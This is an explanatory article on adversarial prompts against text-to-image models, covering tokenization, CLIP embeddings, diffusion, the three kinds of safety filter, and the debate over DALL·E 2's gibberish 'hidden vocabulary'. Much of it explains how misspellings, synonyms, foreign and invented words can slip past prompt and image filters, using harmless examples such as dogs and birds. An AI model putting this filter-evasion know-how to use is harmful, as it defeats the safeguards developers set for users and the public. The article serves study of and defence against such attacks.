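# Adversarial prompts against text-to-image models, including nonsense tokens and made-up words

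## How a text-to-image system reads a prompt, and where its filters sit

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Much of the research on manipulating these models concerns two systems released in 2022: DALL·E 2, which OpenAI ran as a closed online service, and Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Both came with a safety filter, which blocks a request that seems likely to produce an image the developer doesn't allow.

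An adversarial prompt is one chosen to make the model draw something the wording does not appear to ask for, or something a filter should have stopped. Some look like nonsense. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported that a string of apparent gibberish made DALL·E 2 draw birds, and warned that such strings might get past filters that check only text. In *SNEAKYPROMPT*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) automated the search for words that get past a filter, and illustrated it with invented words for cats and dogs.

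Both results come from the software's normal operation rather than from a bug in the usual sense. The software splits the prompt into pieces, turns them into numbers and draws an image from the numbers. A harmless prompt such as "a bird on a branch" goes through the same steps.

### Cutting the prompt into tokens

A neural network works on numbers, so the software first cuts the prompt into units from a fixed list, called tokens, and replaces each token with its position in that list. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one, because a list of only whole words would fail on any word it lacked. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, solved this problem for translation software with byte pair encoding (BPE), which they adapted from a 1994 data compression algorithm. BPE starts with single characters, then repeatedly joins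 the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a training text and adds the result to the list.

Take an invented training text that contains "bird" eight times, "birch" three times, "branch" five times and "ranch" twice. Each word starts out as a row of letters plus a mark for the end of the word, here a raised dot, so that "bird" is b, i, r, d, ·. The pair b + i occurs eleven times (eight birds and three birches). The pair i + r also occurs eleven times, and where two pairs tie, the one that comes first in the text wins. The first eight merges are then:

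| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b + i | 11 | bi |
| 2 | bi + r | 11 | bir |
| 3 | c + h | 10 | ch |
| 4 | ch + · | 10 | ch· |
| 5 | bir + d | 8 | bird |
| 6 | bird + · | 8 | bird· |
| 7 | r + a | 7 | ra |
| 8 | ra + n | 7 | ran |

The method's only setting is the number of merges. If the developer stops here, the vocabulary holds seventeen pieces: eight letters, the end mark and eight merged pieces. "Bird" is a single token, "birch" becomes bir + ch·, and "branch" becomes b + ran + ch·. Frequency determines the pieces, whether or not they match syllables or units of meaning, which is why "ch" at the end of a word has become a unit and "branch" has not.

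This tokenizer can also process made-up words. It splits "birranch" into letters, applies the eight merges in order and produces bir + ran + ch·. The same process turns "drinch" into d + r + i + n + ch·. Neither word causes an error, because the software never has to find a whole word in its vocabulary. If no merges apply, it uses single letters. Sennrich and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which a vocabulary learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unknown word "lower" into "low" and "er".

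There are two exceptions: characters that never occurred in the training text, and fragments that the merges always absorbed into something longer. The piece "bi" above is an example of the second, because every "bi" in the small corpus was merged into "bir". A network trained on that corpus would never have received "bi" as a separate token. Sennrich and colleagues observed no such fragments at test time, and they note that undoing a merge or two would fix the problem.

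They wanted the network to accept unknown words because they hypothesized that it could work out many of them from their parts, as a competent translator does with a new compound. When they examined 100 rare tokens in their German training data, they found 56 compounds, 21 names and 6 loanwords, most of which looked translatable piece by piece. The method is meant to let a network process words absent from its training data, and it treats invented words the same way.

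### From tokens to embeddings

The next component is the text encoder, the network that turns the tokens into the vectors that steer image generation. A vector that represents a token, a text or an image is called an embedding. For DALL·E 2 and the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the important encoder is the one in CLIP, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a text encoder that converts the prompt to lower case, splits it by BPE with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and accepts at most 76 tokens. That vocabulary is large enough to include most common English words whole, so "a bird on a branch" very likely becomes five tokens, plus a start marker and an end marker.

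Each token starts with its own embedding, which is a vector. The base version of the encoder has twelve layers, and in each one a token's vector is updated with information from the tokens before it. If "bird" comes before "branch" in the prompt, the final vector for "branch" also depends on "bird". The end marker comes after all the other tokens, so its vector can draw on all of them. CLIP rescales and projects that vector and uses the result as the embedding of the whole text.

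CLIP has a second encoder for images, which places pictures in the same space as texts. To compare two embeddings it uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Real embeddings are long (the CLIP image embeddings in DALL·E 2 have 1,024 entries), but two entries are enough to see the arithmetic. Say the text "a bird on a branch" has the embedding (4, 3), a photograph of a bird (3, 4), a photograph of a lizard on a branch (5, 0) and a photograph of a dog (−3, 4). All four vectors have length 5. Then:

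- text and bird: (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 24/25 = 0.96
- text and lizard: (4×5 + 3×0) / 25 = 20/25 = 0.80
- text and dog: (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0

Doubling the bird's vector to (6, 8) would leave its score at 0.96, because only direction counts.

Training gives these directions their meaning. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained both encoders together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows 32,768 × 32,768, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of a text with an image, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others. To compare candidates, the procedure divides each similarity by a "temperature" and takes the exponential of the result. The temperature starts at 0.07 and is tuned during training. This calculation magnifies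 small differences. At a temperature of 0.07, the gap between 0.96 and 0.80 in the example makes the bird about ten times as probable a match as the lizard.

The researchers had first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this scaled badly. They settled on the easier task of predicting which text belongs to which picture. This task does not reward the encoder for separating words from non-words, which matters for adversarial prompts. Any string that the tokenizer can split receives an embedding, and some pictures will lie closer to that embedding's direction than others.

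### From embeddings to a picture

DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion both draw by diffusion. During training, the developers add random noise to an image and have a network predict the noise from the spoiled result. After enough practice at this, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image is left. The text enters as a hint. In Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work on which Stable Diffusion rests, the quantity to minimise is the average of

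‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise actually added, z_t the noisy image at step t, τ(y) the encoded text, and ε_θ the network's guess at the noise. The better the guess, the smaller the squared difference. A text that tells the network something about the image makes the guess easier, and training therefore pushes the network to use it.

To save computing time, Rombach and colleagues run this process on a compressed version of the image. One half of a separate network compresses the image, and the other half expands the finished result into pixels. *A-STAR* (2023) lists the steps: encode the prompt, sample random noise, run T denoising steps, and decode the result.

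The text reaches the denoising network through cross-attention. At every step, each region of the unfinished image produces a query vector and each token of the prompt produces a key vector. The better a query and a key match, the more of that token's information flows into that region. The strength of the match can be plotted as a map over the image for each token. In an example in *A-STAR*, the maps for "cat" and "bird" fall on the parts of the picture where the cat and the bird appear. The fragments of an invented word would also have keys, and the network would use them in the same way.

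In the 2021 paper, Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder that supplies τ(y) jointly with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion v1, released by CompVis, instead uses a fixed, pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder, according to its model card. Training the image model therefore left the encoder unchanged, including any flaws. The encoder is also public, so anyone can run it and inspect the embedding of any string without sending a request to an image service.

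DALL·E 2 takes a longer route. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, use CLIP's space twice. A first network, the prior, takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding and generates a CLIP *image* embedding, which amounts to a guess at where a matching picture would lie. A second network, the decoder, draws a picture from that image embedding by diffusion. In symbols, for a picture x, a caption y and an image embedding z,

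P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

with the prior supplying the last factor and the decoder the one before it. The prior produces two candidate embeddings and keeps the one that agrees better with the text embedding. The decoder's picture measures only 64 by 64 pixels, and two further diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side. CLIP stays unchanged throughout the training of the prior and the decoder.

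The decoder also receives the caption through another text encoder. Ramesh and colleagues kept this encoder in the hope that it would pick up aspects of language that CLIP misses, such as which adjective belongs to which noun, but it helped little with this. When they skipped the prior and gave the decoder the text embedding as though it were an image embedding, the pictures were worse but still reasonable. With the caption alone, they were clearly the worst. These results suggest that what the decoder draws for "a bird on a branch" depends largely on how CLIP embeds the sentence, and the same would hold for gibberish.

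Newer generators depart from this design. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, added a second text encoder to Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen had already replaced CLIP with a language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a larger change, in which the chat model itself generates images autoregressively, meaning piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a new mode in which the system can reason and search the web before it generates an image. OpenAI has since moved on to version 2.6, which *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) presented in November. Findings about CLIP-based systems can't be assumed to hold for these models without new tests.

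### Three places for a filter

Let G(p) be the image the generator produces from the prompt p, and let F(p) be the safety filter's verdict, with F(p) = 0 if the request passes and F(p) = 1 if the filter blocks it. Where a service runs several filters in a row, F(p) = 1 if any of them blocks the request. Yang and colleagues found no existing classification of these filters, so they drew up their own, which sorts them by whether they work on the text, the image, or both. To see how these types differ, suppose a service forbids pictures of birds.

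A prompt filter checks p before the generator starts. The simplest kind is a blocklist of forbidden words. If "bird" is on the list, the filter blocks "a bird on a branch" with almost no computation, but it lets "a robin on a branch" through unless "robin" is listed too. A more elaborate filter computes an embedding of the text and blocks everything within a set distance of a forbidden phrase, or uses a trained classifier. Either has a fair chance of blocking the robin prompt. But no prompt filter has access to G(p), so it can only predict the picture from the words, using its own list or network. If the generator's encoder puts an invented word close to "bird" and the filter's encoder does not, the filter cannot detect the mismatch.

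An image filter runs after generation and checks the picture, G(p). It is typically a classifier trained on labelled examples of allowed and forbidden pictures. It classifies only the pixels, so the same picture of a bird gets the same result whether the prompt was "bird", "robin" or gibberish. However, the service must generate the whole picture before the filter can reject it. The filter also lacks any evidence the prompt would have given of the user's purpose, and it depends on how well its training examples cover what the generator can draw. Because G starts from random noise, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and the filter can allow one and reject another, so F(p) is strictly speaking probabilistic.

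A text-image filter compares text with an image, usually by cosine similarity in CLIP's space. The one that ships with Stable Diffusion computes the embedding of the finished picture and measures its similarity to the stored text embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. With the numbers used earlier, a filter that had stored (4, 3) for "bird" and blocked everything from 0.9 upwards would stop the bird at 0.96 and pass the lizard at 0.80. Yang and colleagues class Stable Diffusion's filter as a text-image filter because it uses text embeddings. However, the 17 concepts come from the developer, and the filter never compares the picture with the user's prompt, so it has no more information about the request than an image filter has. A filter that compared G(p) with p could detect content in the picture that the prompt didn't mention, though it would still depend on the quality of the embeddings.

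An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests that a filter relying on CLIP similarity scores can misjudge an image embedding from which the generator draws correctly. They used a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with the written word "iPod" placed on it. Given three possible labels, CLIP assigned 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet when the researchers passed the photograph's embedding to the DALL·E 2 decoder, it drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding therefore contained information about the apple that the decoder used but the similarity scores for a short list of labels did not reveal.

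Current services place checks at several points. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model first tests the request against the company's policies. A second model, which handles both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the image generator, and later checks the finished picture before the user gets it. The prompt p can also now include more than the user's last line, because a generator inside a chat model can draw on the earlier conversation and on uploaded pictures, as OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) explains. A filter that read only the last line would therefore miss part of the input.

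The same system card reports results for a set of test prompts that OpenAI had designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of the two models in that release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have resulted in forbidden images reaching the user. These are OpenAI's own figures, based on automated labelling and on prompts it chose to be difficult, so they don't show how the system performs in ordinary use. In about three cases out of four, G(p) was harmless and the filters had nothing to stop, so F(p) = 0 on its own does not mean that an attack succeeded.

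## What makes a prompt adversarial

Researchers took the idea of an adversarial prompt from earlier work on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "bird" or "lizard" to a picture. An adversarial example for a classifier is an input deliberately altered so that the model errs where a person would not. This definition doesn't transfer directly to prompts, because text consists of discrete tokens and a prompt has no single correct image.

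### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The term "adversarial" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels of a photograph could make a network misclassify it. On some sets of photographs, viewers could not see the changes. In one figure, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Networks with other designs or training data often misclassified the same altered pictures.

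Let x be the original picture, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1. Let x′ be the altered picture, C the classifier and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the attacker's task as

minimise ‖x − x′‖² subject to C(x′) = t and x′ ∈ [0, 1]^m

The attacker looks for the nearest picture that receives the wrong label. In practice, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement C(x′) = t with a penalty that shrinks as the classifier assigns t a higher probability, then adjusted the balance between penalty and distance until they found a small change that produced the label t.

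This search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the most damaging change within that limit:

maximise J(θ, x + η, y) subject to |η_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here η is the change, ε is the furthest any pixel may move, and θ stands for the network's weights. J is the cost used in training, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Their fast gradient sign method finds an approximate answer in one step:

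η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss. The method changes every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For a linear classifier the step is exact, and a small one is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an invented classifier multiplies each of four pixels by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "bird", and anything else means "lizard". With ε = 0.05, an attack on a picture of a bird lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others:

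| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 |

The original total is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, a bird. The new total is 0.9 − 0.45 + 0.75 − 1.3 = −0.1, a lizard. Raising all four pixels by 0.05 would have shifted the total by only 0.1, because the effects partly cancel. The attack instead changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the total, so the shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.05 × 8 = 0.4.

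For n pixels with an average weight size of m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With 10,000 pixels and the same average weight size, a change of 0.00002 per pixel would also shift the total by 0.4. Many invisible changes to a large picture can therefore together change its label.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because neural networks behave so linearly. With ε = 0.25, their method raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on handwritten 3s and 7s, though people could still read the digits. With an ε of only 0.007, it also changed how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified a photograph. The explanation has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the central assumption that a network is linear around a given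 input, and found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

### What counts as a small change to a text

Small numerical changes like those used against images cannot be applied directly to text. An attacker can add 0.05 to a pixel but not to the word "bird". The attacker could in principle shift the embedding of "bird" slightly, but the result would almost never be the embedding of another token, and a user can only type tokens. A reader can also see a changed word. According to Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, this is why adversarial changes to text, unlike those to images, can usually be distinguished from the original.

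Researchers therefore replaced the requirement "too small to see" with "does not change the meaning". Misspelling a word, as in "n1ce" for "nice", can meet this requirement. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) adds the condition that readers must be able to correct the misspelling. But software can correct it too, and according to *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), a simple spell checker in front of the model is enough of a defence.

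The other early approach was to swap words for synonyms, which a spell checker does not flag. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a search that needs no gradients. It picks a word at random, looks for replacements with a similar meaning that fit the context, and keeps those that move the classifier towards the wrong label. Few synonyms are exact, so the attacker has to show that the new text means the same as the original. Work on word replacement continues, for instance in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

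In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way to use the gradient despite the gaps between tokens. The gradient contains a number for each possible character at each position in the text. Subtracting the current character's number from a candidate's gives an estimate of how much the swap would raise the loss. For example, if the last letter of "mood" has the number 0.2 and the candidates "k" and "P" have 0.5 and 1.1 (invented figures), the estimated increases are 0.3 and 0.9, so the program ranks "P" higher. One pass through the network and one gradient calculation are enough to rank every possible swap. These are only estimates, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and replacing a letter is a large one.

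The swap from "mood" to "mooP", an example from the paper, changed a classifier's label for a news item about the Soweto township from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. The method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles tested, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Human readers hardly noticed a difference, and their median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

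Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if it produced a string outside the classifier's vocabulary, since a real word was more likely to alter the meaning. After they changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the classifier's embedding space were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the closest five. They attribute this to the design of character-level models, which compute an embedding for any string, whereas a word-level model replaces every unknown word with the same "unknown" token. CLIP's tokenizer resembles the character-level design in this respect because it breaks unknown words into fragments.

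Replacing whole words was harder for them because a swap can change the meaning of the text. Changing "good" to "bad" should change a classifier's output, so the new output is not an error. To preserve meaning, they accepted a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they excluded very common words. These rules ruled out nearly every swap, and they could fool a film review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

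### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the idea of a disguised change. They searched for a short sequence of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output when placed in front of any input at all. If a is the trigger, t a text from a collection T, f the model and ỹ the wrong label, the task is to

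minimise, over a, the average of L(ỹ, f(a; t)) for t drawn from T

where (a; t) means the trigger followed by the text, and the loss L is low when the model favours ỹ. The search starts from a placeholder such as "the the the" and uses a HotFlip-style estimate to replace one token after another, averaging over a batch of texts each time.

The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for a classifier of film reviews. Adding those three words to the front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. The researchers had excluded words that express an opinion, because the search could otherwise have found a trivial trigger such as "awful".

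Some triggers were ordinary words. In a test where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The same word cut the accuracy of another model, which the researchers had not used in the search, from 90.88% to 0.50% on such pairs. Wallace and colleagues traced these triggers to known biases in the training data, which make "nobody" a strong statistical clue for the model even though it looks out of place to a reader. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes earlier nonsense triggers as irregular enough for simple heuristics to detect, and its method aims for natural-sounding ones instead.

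The same researchers tried triggers on GPT-2, a language model that continues a text. They aimed to raise the probability of a whole set of texts with similar content, because a good language model adapts its continuation to what the user wrote and they could not target one exact output. A trigger they found with the smallest version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. This experiment is the closest to an attack on an image generator, because continuing a text, like generating an image, has no correct answer.

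### Defining the attack when there is no right answer

A classifier shown a bird should answer "bird", but a generator given "a bird on a branch" may draw any of countless acceptable pictures. For a string of gibberish, nobody can say which picture would be correct. Often the attacker also has no original prompt to stay close to. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, point out that attacks on text classifiers modify a clean text, whereas people write prompts from scratch.

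They define the attack by what the attacker may use and what the attacker wants. Let P_allow be the set of permitted prompts, R a picture that the generator draws from the prompt p, and ℓ(R) a loss that is low when the picture is the kind the attacker seeks. An adversarial prompt is one that solves

minimise, over p in P_allow, the expected value of ℓ(R)

To make the generator draw dogs, they set the loss ℓ(R) to minus the logarithm of the probability that a separate image classifier gives to "dog". They estimate the expected loss from five pictures, since the generator starts from different noise each time. The logarithm favours prompts that work consistently. Suppose one prompt produces five pictures with a dog probability of 0.80 each, and another produces four with 0.99 and one with 0.01. The average probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.79, but the average loss is 0.22 for the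 first prompt and 0.93 for the second.

Without a restriction on P_allow, "a picture of a dog" would count as a successful adversarial prompt for generating dogs. Maus and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, the attacker may use any tokens. In the second, they bar every token that on its own leads to pictures with more than about a 5% probability of showing the target (a log probability above −3.0). For dogs, this rules out "puppy", "labrador" and dog emojis. In the third, the attacker must also put the permitted tokens in front of a fixed text about something else, such as "a picture of a mountain", and still obtain dogs. Barring these tokens serves the same purpose as Wallace and colleagues' ban on opinion words, which is to exclude trivial solutions.

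The formula describes the best prompt but sets no standard that a prompt must meet. Maus and colleagues counted a search as successful if the image classifier ranked the target first for most of the five pictures. Their search method, a form of Bayesian optimisation, is not part of the definition.

Yang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to search for replacement words, start from the safety filter. Take a target prompt p_t that the filter blocks, so that F(p_t) = 1. A prompt p_a is adversarial relative to p_t if

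F(p_a) = 0, and G(p_a) has similar visual semantics to G(p_t)

A prompt must meet both conditions, so one that passes the filter but loses the content of the picture does not count. A prompt is adversarial only in relation to one that the filter blocked, which serves as the clean example. The paper describes F as indicating whether the picture has sensitive content, but the definition makes sense only if F is the filter's verdict, which can be wrong. If F were always right, a picture similar to a forbidden one would normally be forbidden too, and hardly any prompt could meet both conditions. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "similar".

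The two groups worked at the same time on different problems. Yang and colleagues remark that Maus and colleagues wanted to produce a target class from meaningless tokens with no filter present, and they report that this method failed to get past DALL·E 2's filter. On a system with no filter, no prompt would count as adversarial under Yang and colleagues' definition, but Maus and colleagues' definition would still apply.

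### Four ways to ask for a dog

Consider four substitutes for "dog": the misspelling "d0g", the synonym "hound", the Spanish "perro" and the gibberish "legrfy". The last comes from an early version of the paper by Yang and colleagues, in which DALL·E 2 drew a dog from a sentence about a "legrfy" on a sofa. Assume that the generator draws a dog in all four cases. Whether each substitute counts as adversarial then depends on the definition and, for filter bypass, on the filter:

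| Substitute | Lowest loss, dog tokens barred | Filter bypass, blocklist with only "dog" | Filter bypass, image filter for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "d0g" | Yes, if no piece draws dogs alone | Yes | Only if the filter errs |
| "hound" | No, if it is a single token | Yes | Only if the filter errs |
| "perro" | Depends on how it splits | Yes | Only if the filter errs |
| "legrfy" | Yes, if no piece draws dogs alone | Yes | Only if the filter errs |

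The rule in the second column can allow or bar a foreign word depending on how the tokenizer splits it. Foreign words can produce the right pictures because, as Millière notes, training sets gathered from the internet often contain captions in several languages. The rule bars "perro" if it is a single token that produces dogs, but allows it if the tokenizer splits it into two fragments that don't produce dogs on their own. The outcome would depend on how often certain letters occurred together in the tokenizer's training text. The rule also checks tokens one at a time, so a plain description of a dog in permitted words could count as adversarial even though any reader would understand it.

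Whether a prompt counts as a filter bypass depends on the filter. The word "hound" is adversarial against a one-word blocklist, but not after the developer adds it to the list, even though the prompt and the picture are the same. A good image filter would stop all four. In their own illustration, Yang and colleagues used a filter of roughly this kind, a version of Stable Diffusion's filter altered to block cats and dogs, but the pictures passed.

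Neither definition requires nonsense. The final version of Yang and colleagues' paper replaces the invented words with mostly ordinary ones, and DALL·E 2 draws a cat from a sentence about petting an "adorable little glucose". The rest of the sentence probably helps. Another example replaces "dog" with "maintenance" but keeps the wet nose and the owner's hand, details that would make most readers think of a dog too. These examples show that the whole prompt produces the picture, but not how much the substituted word contributes.

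Millière concedes that gibberish prompts are not adversarial in the traditional sense of a small change with a large effect, but he counts them as adversarial in a broader sense because someone has designed them to look meaningless and harmless to people while producing specific images. By that standard, "legrfy" qualifies, "hound" does not, and "perro" depends on whether the reader knows Spanish. This definition is closer to the everyday idea of a hidden request, but it is harder to measure because settling a borderline case would require a survey of readers.

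The misspelling "mooP" fooled the news classifier, though the meaning stayed the same for readers. Writing "d0g" to get past a blocklist fools only the filter, since the generator's output stays the same. An attack on a filtered generator is therefore a classical adversarial example against the filter, with the added condition that the generator must still draw the intended picture.

More recent papers use the term more loosely. In *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on defences, the attacker wants unsafe pictures from a system that may combine a text filter with a generator whose developers have suppressed certain concepts. Yang and colleagues' definition relies on comparison with a blocked prompt, so it doesn't cover suppression, where the generator may accept the plain request but draw something harmless. *AEIOU* (2024), also on defences, applies the term to prompts optimised against a text encoder,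 alternative wordings and prompts that revive a removed concept. It warns that a defence that works against one of these types may fail against another.

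## The gibberish words that DALL·E 2 drew as birds

Yang and colleagues found "legrfy" with an automated search. A year earlier, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin had taken gibberish prompts from DALL·E 2's pictures. Daras announced on Twitter on 31 May 2022 that the model had "a secret language", and he and Dimakis published the paper in June. They had only black-box access, so they could submit prompts and see the pictures but not the tokens or embeddings in between.

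### Sending the model's writing back to it

DALL·E 2 is bad at spelling. When asked for a sign or a caption, it usually draws shapes that look like letters but don't form words. Ramesh and colleagues had listed this among the model's limitations and suggested two causes. The CLIP embedding may not record exactly how a word is spelled, and BPE probably makes this worse by hiding the letters from the model, which can then learn to write a token only if its training pictures showed that token written out. If this explanation is right, the garbled text is a spelling failure, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work as a prompt.

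Daras and Dimakis first asked DALL·E 2 for pictures that would contain writing. Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* lists three of their requests: a book with the word "vegetables" on it, two people talking about vegetables with subtitles, and the word "vegetables" in ten languages. They then transcribed the gibberish in the pictures by eye, submitted it as a new prompt, and checked whether the new pictures had a subject in common. DeepLearning.AI's summary *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* points out that the transcription involved some judgement because many of the letters were distorted.

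The researchers' main example began with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". They read two pieces of text in the resulting picture, "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Used as prompts, the first produced dishes with vegetables and the second produced birds. A picture of two whales talking about food contained the text "Wa ch zod rea", which produced seafood. Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes their report that the gibberish in pictures of the word "airplane" frequently produced airplanes.

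The researchers then tested whether the strings could be used like words. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which combined the bird string with one that seemed to stand for bugs or pests, produced images of birds eating bugs. The prompt "painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced a painting of a bird. The bird string was reliable, but the bug string produced bugs in only about half of the images, and Daras and Dimakis said that other strings as robust as the bird one were hard to find. Some of the transcribed text produced random images.

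### The argument for a hidden vocabulary

From these results the paper concluded that DALL·E 2 seems to have a "hidden vocabulary". Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a scene calls for writing about some subject, DALL·E 2 produces strings that no reader recognises.
2. Some of these strings, submitted as prompts, produce the same kind of picture again and again.
3. Those pictures match the subject that the writing was supposed to be about.
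4. The strings combine with each other and with English, as words do.
5. So the writing is not random, and the model has developed words of its own.

Step 2 alone would show only that some strange prompts give consistent pictures. The claim about a vocabulary depends on step 3, because that step connects what the model writes with what it draws.

The bird string is the best evidence for step 2 but poor evidence for step 3. The farmers were meant to be discussing vegetables, but their subtitle produced birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. But insects, rain, a tractor or soup would have fitted a conversation between farmers just as well, so it is hard to say which picture would have counted against the claim. The vegetables, the seafood and the airplanes support step 3 better, though the whales prompt has a similar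 problem, since many things could pass for whale food.

Step 4 depends heavily on the birds eating bugs, but DALL·E 2 might have drawn bugs whatever the second string was. The first half of the prompt supplies a bird and the English word "eating", and bugs are among the most likely things for a bird to eat. A fair comparison would replace the second string with unrelated gibberish, such as "a bird eating drinch", and count how often bugs appear. If they appear as often as before, the test provides no evidence about what the second string means.

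The result for bugs on their own also needs a comparison with other gibberish. Getting bugs in half of the images would be much less striking if Latin-looking gibberish often produced them. The rate is also uncertain if there were few images. If five out of ten showed bugs, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 81%.

### The objections that summer

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, answered Daras on Twitter within a day or so. His thread opened by denying that DALL·E 2 had a secret language, or at least that anyone had found one yet. He repeated the whales test, and the first few pictures contained no legible text, not even gibberish, according to IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*. When legible text did appear, he read it as "Evve waeles", which he took for either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He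 thought Daras had been lucky that "Wa ch zod rea" produced food. Hilton also found that adding a phrase such as "3D render" changed what some of the other strings produced, but the bird string gave him birds every time.

An invented example shows how luck could produce such matches, as he suspected. Suppose a researcher transcribes 30 strings, each with a one in ten chance of producing pictures that seem to suit the original scene. The researcher should expect three matches, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Real figures are hard to supply because, according to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the paper gave only a handful of quantitative results and did not specify the number of attempts. It did say that finding consistent strings took "a lot of experimentation". A few good matches from an unknown number of tries are weak evidence for step 3.

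Luck of this kind can explain why one of many strings happened to suit its scene, but not why the bird string kept producing birds when Hilton tried it. That result needs another explanation, which need not be that DALL·E 2 has a vocabulary of its own.

On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Joscha Bach wrote in a thread that the bird result was "not a hoax" but that its connection to the writing in the pictures was spurious (Bach, 2022). He argued that the model gives different "secret words" every time, and that some random strings happen to point to a consistent region of the embedding space. He described the model as drawing by gradually adjusting the picture towards the best match with the text, which doesn't fit DALL·E 2's published design with its prior and decoder. But his main point doesn't depend on that description, because either design would start from the same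 text embedding when given the same prompt.

Bach also remarked that the strings look somewhat like what the prompt asked for. This would explain part of step 3 by linking the writing to the scene without an invented word. If DALL·E 2 tries to write "whales" and gets "waeles", the misspelling may share fragments with the real word and produce whales when someone submits it.

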